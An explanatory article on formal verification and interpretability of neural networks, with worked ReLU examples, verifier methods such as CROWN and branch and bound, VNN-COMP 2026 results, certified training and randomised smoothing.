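# Verification and transparency in neural networks: automatic answers to posed questions, and artefacts for people to inspect

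## Two ways of finding out about a neural network

Verification and transparency are two approaches to finding out what a neural network does. In verification, a person writes a precise statement about the network, for example that no slight change to a certain photograph will alter the label the network gives it, and a program tries to prove the statement or find an input that disproves it. Transparency research, usually called interpretability, builds tools that produce something for a person to study, such as a picture, a map laid over an image, a list of features, or a diagram of part of the network. The person then decides what to conclude from it.

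Both approaches address the difficulty of predicting what a neural network will do. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an automatic training process sets the numbers inside a neural network, and there can be billions of them. Someone can print every number and still not know how the network will respond to an input nobody has tried.

### Networks, activations and adversarial examples

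Mathematically, a neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each label the image might have. Between input and output sit layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with one more constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. In many networks the rule is the ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b therefore outputs

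max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. After training, the weights and constants stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to its output, vary from one input to the next. An image classifier's answer is the label with the highest score.

A classifier can label thousands of test images correctly and still mislabel one after a change too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examines one candidate, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but in the worst case the features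 can interfere badly with one another. Experiments on toy models showed that superposition and robustness to adversarial examples each affect the other. Experiments on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, showed only that robustness affects superposition, because there was no method for controlling superposition in a real model.

A verifier can answer the yes or no question of whether an adversarial example exists near a given image without settling the dispute over why such examples exist.

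### Specifications, soundness and completeness

To put such a question to a program, someone has to remove every vague word from it. The result is a specification: a formal statement of which inputs the property covers and what must be true of the outputs. For the photograph, let a be the original image, k its correct label, and ε the most that any pixel may change. The specification then covers every image x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, and it requires that

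sₖ(x) > sⱼ(x) for every label j other than k,

where sₖ(x) is the network's score for label k. An input that the specification covers and on which the network violates it is a counterexample. In this case the counterexample is also an adversarial example.

There are usually too many covered images to test one by one. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey image with 256 levels of brightness can change by at most 8 levels up or down, it has up to 17 possible values. The number of images can then reach 17⁷⁸⁴, which has 965 digits. Testing a million of them may turn up a counterexample, but if it doesn't, there may still be one among the untested images.

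A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole set at once. It takes a network and a specification and returns "proven", a counterexample, or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "proven" for a false property, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proven" would be complete. Designers who have to give one up have good reason to give up completeness, since a wrong "proven" can mislead people, while "unknown" only leaves the question unanswered.

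### Filan's comparison

Daniel Filan compared the two approaches in a short 2019 post, "Verification and Transparency". The *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, lists it among new posts by MIRI's staff and interns. Filan wrote that he had thought about the topic in a general way for a while and had recently thought about it in a more focused way for half an hour. The post contains no experiments, but it is useful for the distinction it draws between the two approaches.

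Filan defines verification and transparency for software in general. Verification is using a program to prove whether or not a system has some property, and transparency is using tools to make clear how the system works. One of his examples of verification is a proof that the compiler for one implementation of the programming language ML preserves the meaning of the programs it translates into machine instructions. The other is a proof that small changes to a neural network's inputs do not change its classifications. His examples of transparency are publishing a program's source code instead of only its machine instructions, and showing what kinds of input a network's neurons (its units) are sensitive to.

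He then claims that verification and transparency are closely related because they serve the same end. Some people may want a transparent system for aesthetic reasons, but otherwise the purpose is to let an audience learn about the system, so that their beliefs depend on what it is really like. People who have learned about a system in this way can establish that it has certain properties, which is also the purpose of a verifier.

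That describes what an artefact ought to achieve, and Filan's examples achieve it to different degrees. The source code, together with the rules of the language, determines what the program will do. A picture of what one neuron responds to covers only one of thousands or millions of neurons, and a viewer can misunderstand it even if it is accurate.

Filan distinguishes verification from transparency by where the proposition comes from. The user of a verifier has to supply a proposition, which the program then tries to prove or disprove. A transparency tool provides an artefact that makes many propositions easier to prove or disprove, including ones that nobody had in mind when making it. Its user does not have to start with a proposition. A mathematician studying an unfamiliar object may notice something, prove a small lemma about it, get an idea for another lemma from the first, and look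 again. Filan thinks people can use artefacts in the same way, mixing steps of specifying propositions with steps of proving them.

Some things help with both verification and transparency. Many programming languages have type signatures, which are short declarations of the kind of data a function takes and returns, such as text in and a whole number out. The compiler uses them to prove that certain errors cannot occur, and people reading the program use them to see what the functions are for. Filan's other example is a mathematics textbook. Its author has proved many separate propositions, and readers come to understand the objects these describe, partly from the theorems and partly from how the proofs work.

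### The discussion of the post

One comment under the post was a draft entry for Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a weekly publication on research relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the entry's summary of Filan's distinction, transparency gives the user an artefact for answering questions such as "why did the neural net predict that this was a tennis ball?", while verification automatically answers questions the user poses, such as "is there an adversarial example for this image?"

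The samples also differ in how precisely their questions can be stated. The question about adversarial examples becomes exact once someone chooses ε. Nobody has an equally standard way of making the tennis ball question exact, because it leaves open what would count as a reason, which could be a region of the image, a feature inside the network, or something in the training data. Some questions go to people because nobody has yet stated them precisely enough for a program to answer.

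Another commenter considered the two approaches complementary because more transparency makes verification easier and stronger verification removes the need for more transparency. The first claim is easy to accept, since someone who knows how a system works has a better idea of what to prove and how. The second holds only for questions that somebody has thought to ask, because even a verifier of unlimited power would not detect a fault that no specification covers.

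Another objection was that Filan's examples show only that transparency enables verification, not that the two are the same. Filan answered that he had only called them "sort of the same", and that he had left out that verification also enables transparency. Proving a large number of properties of a system can together give a user an understanding of it. A transparency method can also count as verifying something. Filan's example is that publishing source code verifies that this code compiles into that program, though strictly a reader has to compile it and compare. On this account, both approaches supply artefacts that prove properties of systems, but in different ways.

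A commenter on the type signatures described a program that first searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and then, if it finds one, tries to divide one piece of text by another, which makes no sense. If the hypothesis is true, the search runs forever and the error never happens. A type checker rejects the program regardless, because it cannot determine whether the search will find a counterexample. In the terms used above, the checker is sound but incomplete. The commenter concluded that programmers give up some freedom in what they write to get verification and transparency. Filan agreed but thought the restriction was often an advantage, since one may want to rule out malformed programs. He added that it works best where there is good reason to exclude whatever the method cannot handle.

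Another suggestion fell between the two approaches. It was to notice when a system almost satisfies a compact formal property, generate an input that violates the property, and show the user that input as an artefact to inspect. For example, a network might give nearly every image the same label as its mirror image. A program could find an exception, and a person could judge whether the exception was a mistake or sensible, as when a letter becomes a different letter in the mirror.

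### A network small enough to read

A network with four units is enough to try both approaches on. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1. Four ReLU units each compute one activation, and the output y is their sum:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄

For the input (0.9, 0.4), the network's activations are 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0, and its output is 0.8. Running it on other inputs would produce more facts of this kind.

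Reading the weights gets further. The first two units receive the same quantity with opposite signs. Whenever one of them is positive the other is zero, so their sum is the size of the quantity regardless of sign, |x₁ − x₂|. The other two units form a pair in the same way and add up to |x₁ + x₂ − 1|. Hence

y = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ + x₂ − 1|.

This is correct but does not yet give much of a picture. It helps to measure both inputs from the middle of their range, with u = x₁ − ½ and v = x₂ − ½. The formula becomes y = |u − v| + |u + v|. If u and v have the same sign, |u + v| is the sum of their sizes and |u − v| is the difference of their sizes. If they have opposite signs, it is the other way round. Either way the output is the larger size plus the smaller, plus the larger minus the smaller. The smaller cancels, and what remains is

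y = 2 × the larger of |x₁ − ½| and |x₂ − ½|.

So the network computes a point's distance from the centre of a square, using whichever coordinate is further from the centre. The output is 0 at the centre and 1 along the edge, and the points that share any value in between form the outline of a smaller square.

From this one reading, we can answer many questions about the network. The output can never exceed 1, because neither coordinate can be more than ½ from the middle (a program that bounds the four units one at a time gets a much looser limit). The output is 0 at only one point. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, and neither does replacing x₁ with 1 − x₁. If each input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most 2ε.

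Robustness also follows. Suppose someone uses the network to classify points, labelling a point "outer" when the output is above ½ and "inner" otherwise. The point (0.5, 0.6) has output 0.2, so it is inner, and it stays inner as long as neither coordinate changes by more than 0.15. Adversarial examples exist beyond that limit, such as (0.5, 0.76), which has output 0.52.

A user could have asked a verifier each of these questions and received correct answers without ever learning the formula, but would have had to think of the questions first. Hardly anyone would ask whether replacing x₁ by 1 − x₁ matters before seeing the square, and this is the mixing of looking and proving that Filan describes. Someone designed this example to be readable, with weights that are all 1 or −1 and units that come in opposite pairs. Training does not guarantee a network that is this easy to read.

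### Comparing two tools

Filan's distinction concerns who supplies the proposition. Comparing actual tools takes a little more, and four questions cover most of what is needed. The table gives the answers for a robustness verifier, a picture of what a unit responds to, and the reading of the four-unit network.

| | Robustness verifier | Picture of a unit's preferred inputs | Reading of the four-unit network |
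|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the question? | The user, beforehand | The viewer, often after looking | The reader, along the way |
| Who draws the conclusion? | The program | The viewer | The reader |
| What backs the conclusion? | A proof for every covered input, or a counterexample | The viewer's judgement that the picture is typical of the unit | Algebra that holds for every input |
| How would an error show? | A covered input breaks a "proven" property, or a supposed counterexample turns out to be harmless | In a further experiment, if anyone runs one | An input gives an output that differs from the formula |

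The interpretation of the small network matches the picture in the first two rows and the verifier in the other two. A person chose the questions and drew the conclusions, but a proof supports those conclusions. Human judgement and proof can therefore be combined, at least for a network of this size.

Errors deserve the most attention because some of them are not visible in the result. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false "proven" verdict is harder to catch, because someone has to find an input that violates the property or check the proof. The verifier's output also won't show that a specification fails to express what the user meant. A picture looks the same whether or not the viewer has interpreted it correctly, so the viewer has to test the interpretation on the network. One such test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activations with other values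 to see whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts.

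## How a verifier answers a posed question

Every query to a verifier has the same form. The user supplies a network f, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and the property is true if

for every input x that satisfies the input condition, f(x) satisfies the output condition.

The robustness specification from the previous section, for an image a with the correct label k, fits this form:

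for every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: sₖ(x) − sⱼ(x) > 0 for every label j other than k.

Researchers call the difference sₖ(x) − sⱼ(x) the margin of k over j, and one extra layer at the end of the network can compute it. In a classifier with ten labels, k has nine margins, one over each other label. The property holds if the smallest value of each margin over all the covered images is above zero. Most verification work therefore consists of finding how small or how large a single number can get.

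People also want to prove properties other than robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks, or sets of test queries, in an annual contest between verifiers. In one benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, networks use sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its queries require the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. In another benchmark, a network predicts where a record is stored in a database, and the query sets a limit on the network's error.

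### Looking for a counterexample

Many verifiers first look for a counterexample, because finding one answers the question. A common method is projected gradient descent. The program starts from a covered input, computes which small change would push the output most towards breaking the output condition, and makes that change. If the new input lies outside the covered range, the program moves it back to the nearest covered point. It repeats these steps many times, often from several starting points.

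The four-unit network from the previous section is small enough to do this by hand. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Take the property "the output never exceeds 0.9", and start at (0.9, 0.4), where the output is 0.8. Only the first and third units are on there, so near this point y = 2x₁ − 1, and the way to raise the output is to raise x₁. Raising it as far as the input condition permits leads to (1, 0.4), where the output is 1. That refutes the property. The corner (1, 0) refutes it too, since the first unit outputs 1 there and the other three output 0.

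Running the network once on (1, 0) confirms this answer. No practical number of runs can confirm a "proven" answer, so a sceptic has to check the verifier's reasoning. The competition does not yet require verifiers to write that reasoning down in a form that another program can check.

"Unknown" usually means that the program ran out of time or that its method was too crude for the query.

### Interval bounds

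If the search finds nothing, the verifier has to reason about all the covered inputs together. The simplest way is to pass ranges instead of numbers through the network. Suppose each input to a unit lies in a known range. The sum inside the unit is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom, and it is smallest the other way round. If the sum z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These output ranges are the input ranges for the next layer, so the verifier repeats the calculation until it has a range for the final output. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

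The property "the output never exceeds 1.5" is true, because the largest output is 1. In the four-unit network, all four sums lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and interval bounds give an upper limit of 4 for y. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, so a verifier with no better method has to return "unknown".

The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units' ranges as independent. Each unit can output 1, but the two never do so on the same input, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

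### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each activation depends on the inputs. This would be easy if the units only added and multiplied by constants, but the ReLU has a bend at zero. If l is at least 0, the unit is on for every covered input and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and outputs 0. Researchers call such units stable. In an unstable unit, where l is negative and u is positive, the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines:

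αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the bend and stays on or below the graph for any slope from 0 to 1.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that carries these lines back through the network. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN starts from the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of activations. It replaces each activation with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. What remains is a weighted sum of the activations one layer earlier, and CROWN treats these in the same way until only the inputs are left. The result is a linear upper bound, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ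 + d, which holds for every covered input. If each input can move by at most ε from its value in a, the largest value of this expression is

c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ + d + ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

The verifier computes l and u for the hidden units by running the same calculation on each layer in turn, as if that layer were the output.

In the four-unit network l = −1 and u = 1 for every unit, so each upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the four lines gives

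y ≤ 2 + ½[(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (1 − x₁ − x₂)] = 2.

The terms in brackets cancel because this calculation keeps the connection between the units, which interval bounds lose. The limit falls from 4 to 2, but that is still above 1.5, so the answer remains "unknown". Changing α doesn't help, because the calculation never uses the lower lines when all the weights in the last layer are positive.

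Linear relaxation can succeed on a smaller range of inputs. Suppose again that the network labels a point "inner" if the output is at most 0.5, and take the point (0.5, 0.6) with ε = 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The four upper lines now add up to x₂ − 0.2. Since x₂ is at most 0.7, the output is at most 0.5, so every point in the range is labelled inner. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 0.8, which is too high to prove this. The label is in fact safe up to ε = 0.15, but linear relaxation can prove it only up to ε = 0.1, and interval bounds only up to ε = 0.0625.

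Here, 0.1 is a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues computed such bounds for image classifiers. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 units. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each unit, depending on l and u, and its certified distances were up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. It also works for units with curved responses, such as the sigmoid, as long as one can draw a line above the curve and another below it.

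A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can only make the verifier return "unknown" more often.

### Exact methods

Once we fix which units are on and which are off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can find its largest value exactly. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a solver that tries every on/off pattern can end up with 2ⁿ separate problems for n ReLU units, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units.

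Mixed-integer programming leaves the bookkeeping to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable unit gets an extra variable d, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and the output h of the unit has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The second and fourth conditions force h = z when d = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when d = 0, so together they describe the ReLU exactly. If the solver temporarily allows d to take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible h is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from before. Solvers use this easier problem to discard many patterns without trying them. Tight values of l and u make this pruning more effective and also reveal stable units, which need no d.

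Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and inequalities. The user adds the opposite of the output condition to the system, so any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the condition is proved. Each ReLU becomes two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Reluplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break the limits on the variables or the ReLU relations, and it repairs these violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to assume that a unit is on or off, and it goes back if the assumption leads to a contradiction. In the experiments, many ReLUs never needed such an assumption, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

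### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines fast bounds with case distinctions. The verifier first bounds the output over all the covered inputs. If the bound is too loose, it picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. It bounds each case separately, drops those that satisfy the property, and splits the others further.

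For "the output never exceeds 1.5", the first split achieves nothing. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0. The other two units are still unstable, and their upper lines add up to 1. The bound is then x₁ − x₂ + 1, which reaches 2 at the corner (1, 0), no better than before. The other half of the square gives 2 as well. But after a further split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1, no unstable units remain:

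| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | 1 − 2x₂ | 1 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 2x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 1 − 2x₁ | 1 |

Every covered input falls under at least one of the four cases, so the output never exceeds 1, which proves the property. The four units need only four cases rather than sixteen because they come in opposite pairs, and each split settles both units in a pair.

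The verifier can also split the inputs, and cutting the square into quarters proves this property too. In the quarter where both inputs are at most ½, the third unit is off, the fourth outputs 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the upper lines of the first two add up to ½. The output is therefore at most 1.5, which is just low enough to prove the property, and the other quarters give the same limit. Splitting the inputs works well for a network with a handful of them. Halving every range is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072 input values, so verifiers usually split on units instead.

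The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a way of using the case distinctions in the bounds. The proof in the table above doesn't need the conditions in the first two columns, because each formula stays at or below 1 over the whole square, but proofs for larger networks usually do need such conditions. In a case where z ≥ 0, the verifier can add βz to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound still holds for every input in that case. A well-chosen β lowers the bound's maximum over the whole input range. The program finds good values of β by gradient methods, much as it does for α, and can process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

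Bound propagation on its own is incomplete, as the failure at 1.5 showed. Branch and bound on ReLU units may take a long time, but it can be complete because in the worst case it continues until every unit is fixed, and linear programming then settles each remaining case with a proof or a counterexample.

### Why some queries take so long

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Whether a property has a counterexample is such a problem, because one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it.

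A classic member of the class is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true. To translate it, let each input of a network stand for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The formula is true when the units for all its clauses output 0. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but the specification can rule these out by requiring that a − ReLU(2a − 1) be zero for each input a, which happens only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input meets these requirements could therefore also quickly decide whether the formula can be true.

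No complete verifier can be fast on all queries unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe. On some networks, its running time will grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Better engineering can let a verifier handle larger networks before it becomes too slow, but it can't eliminate this growth.

The result concerns the worst case, so the queries people actually pose may be easier. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 random formulas translated into networks in this way, with up to 100 statements each, and in 2026 four tools solved all of them. The result also does not limit incomplete methods. Bound propagation without splitting is fast on any network of moderate size, but it sometimes returns "unknown".

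### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the position and movement of the aircraft and an intruder, and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn. The team proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and that it is never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

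These statements are much more useful than robustness around a single image because they cover whole regions of possible encounters, and an engineer can see why an aircraft should satisfy them. They are easier to write because the five inputs have physical meanings, whereas "all pictures of a pedestrian" is harder to describe in terms of pixels.

The networks have since become a standard benchmark. Four of the ten original properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2017 the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but a network of 300 units with five inputs is no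 longer hard to verify.

### The 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP presented the latest results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries. Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third, ahead of George Mason University's NeuralSAT, which borrows techniques from solvers for logical formulas.

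| Tool | Score | Solved | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Each query has a time limit, and all the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points whether it is a proof or a counterexample, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks gets 100.

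For most queries nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample must produce it, and the competition organisers run the network on it. If no one produces a valid counterexample, a "proven" answer counts as correct. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the organisers therefore fixed the software for the check and rejected any counterexample outside the exact input range.

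SuperSimple, which finished ninth of thirteen, is a baseline without branch and bound. It runs an attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The gap in proofs was wider on a benchmark of 200 queries about CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both tools found 33 counterexamples there, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones tested what branch and bound adds.

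α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 queries. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The scores don't show how much verifiers improved between the two years, because the main track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks and each score depends on how well the other tools did.

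### How large the networks are

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The 18 queries about it allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and Vibecheck proved 16. The vision transformers in the competition are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of the 200 queries about them. These transformers are cut-down versions of a modern design, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The permitted change in these queries was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in a standard image file.

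The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and the number of units that are unstable over the covered inputs matters more. If a change is very small or affects few pixels, most units may stay on or stay off even in a huge network, so the verifier has few units to split on. One benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units, and this makes the same property harder to verify. Transformers pose an additional difficulty because they multiply activations by one another and contain other curved operations, so fixing which units are on or off does not make them linear.

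The result on the transformers also shows a weakness of the scoring. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proven and received full marks because no one produced a counterexample. Its answers may be right, but a false "proven" would be unlikely to be detected here, because the proposers had removed the images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN fell 56 points short of a perfect score, 38.5 of them on this benchmark.

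Some queries about ordinary image classifiers are also hard, even when developers have trained the classifiers to be easier to verify. Before the competition, the proposer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It left 2,994 unanswered, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the networks. The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many of the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

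## Extending verification to larger models

The transformers in the 2026 competition have at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is almost a million times larger, and no current verifier can prove a robustness property of a network that size. To get guarantees for larger models, researchers train networks that are easier to verify, accept a small chance that a guarantee is false, or ask an easier question.

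### Training a network to be easy to verify

Ordinary training takes no account of whether anyone will be able to prove anything about the finished network. Certified training does, because it includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that interval bounds work well for this, although they are the crudest bounds a verifier can use. Their loss for one image is

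L = κ ℓ(z) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ).

Here z is the network's scores on the image itself, and ℓ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct label scores well above the others. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct label with the highest they allow for every other label. If the correct label still has the highest score in ẑ, the interval bounds prove that the image has no adversarial example within ε. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and provability.

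Suppose a network with two labels gives an image a score of 2.0 for the correct label and 0.5 for the other. Interval bounds put the first score between 1.2 and 2.8 and the second between −0.4 and 1.4. The worst-case scores are 1.2 and 1.4, so the bounds don't prove that the correct label always scores higher, even though the network classifies the image correctly. The loss is 0.20 for the actual scores and 0.80 for the worst-case ones, and with κ = ½ the total is 0.50.

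Training can reduce the second part by moving the scores further apart or by narrowing the intervals. The width of a unit's interval depends on the sizes of its weights, which training controls. Training gradually changes the network until the crude bounds are fairly tight for it, so their looseness on ordinary networks matters much less. The bounds are also quick to compute, which keeps each training step fast. Gowal and colleagues had to introduce the second part gradually to keep training stable. They started with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowered κ to ½ and raised ε to its full value.

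All the leading methods are still based on interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final output. MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss on an adversarial example found by projected gradient descent. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box of images around such an example. SABR's bounds are not sound because they leave out some permitted images, but this doesn't invalidate the guarantee, which comes from a verifier that checks the finished network.

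In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They searched automatically for good settings for each method, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the label.

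| Permitted change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| 2/255 | Interval bounds only | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds only | 50.98% | 35.35% |

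Ordinary training produces classifiers that label well over 90% of these photographs correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by more than ten percentage points at 2/255, and at 8/255 the networks mislabel almost half of the unaltered images. Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32% of the images in 2018, and with better tuning their method now does as well as its successors. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy was 30.67% for changes of only 1/255.

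These figures are somewhat too high. To keep their numbers comparable with others', Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings based on results on the test images. When they used separate images instead, the results were worse. Certified training also gives no information about an existing network, since it produces a different one.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires only running a network many times, not analysing its weights. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with random noise added. The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

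Let A be the most common label, pA the probability that f gives it to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the label A to every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64.

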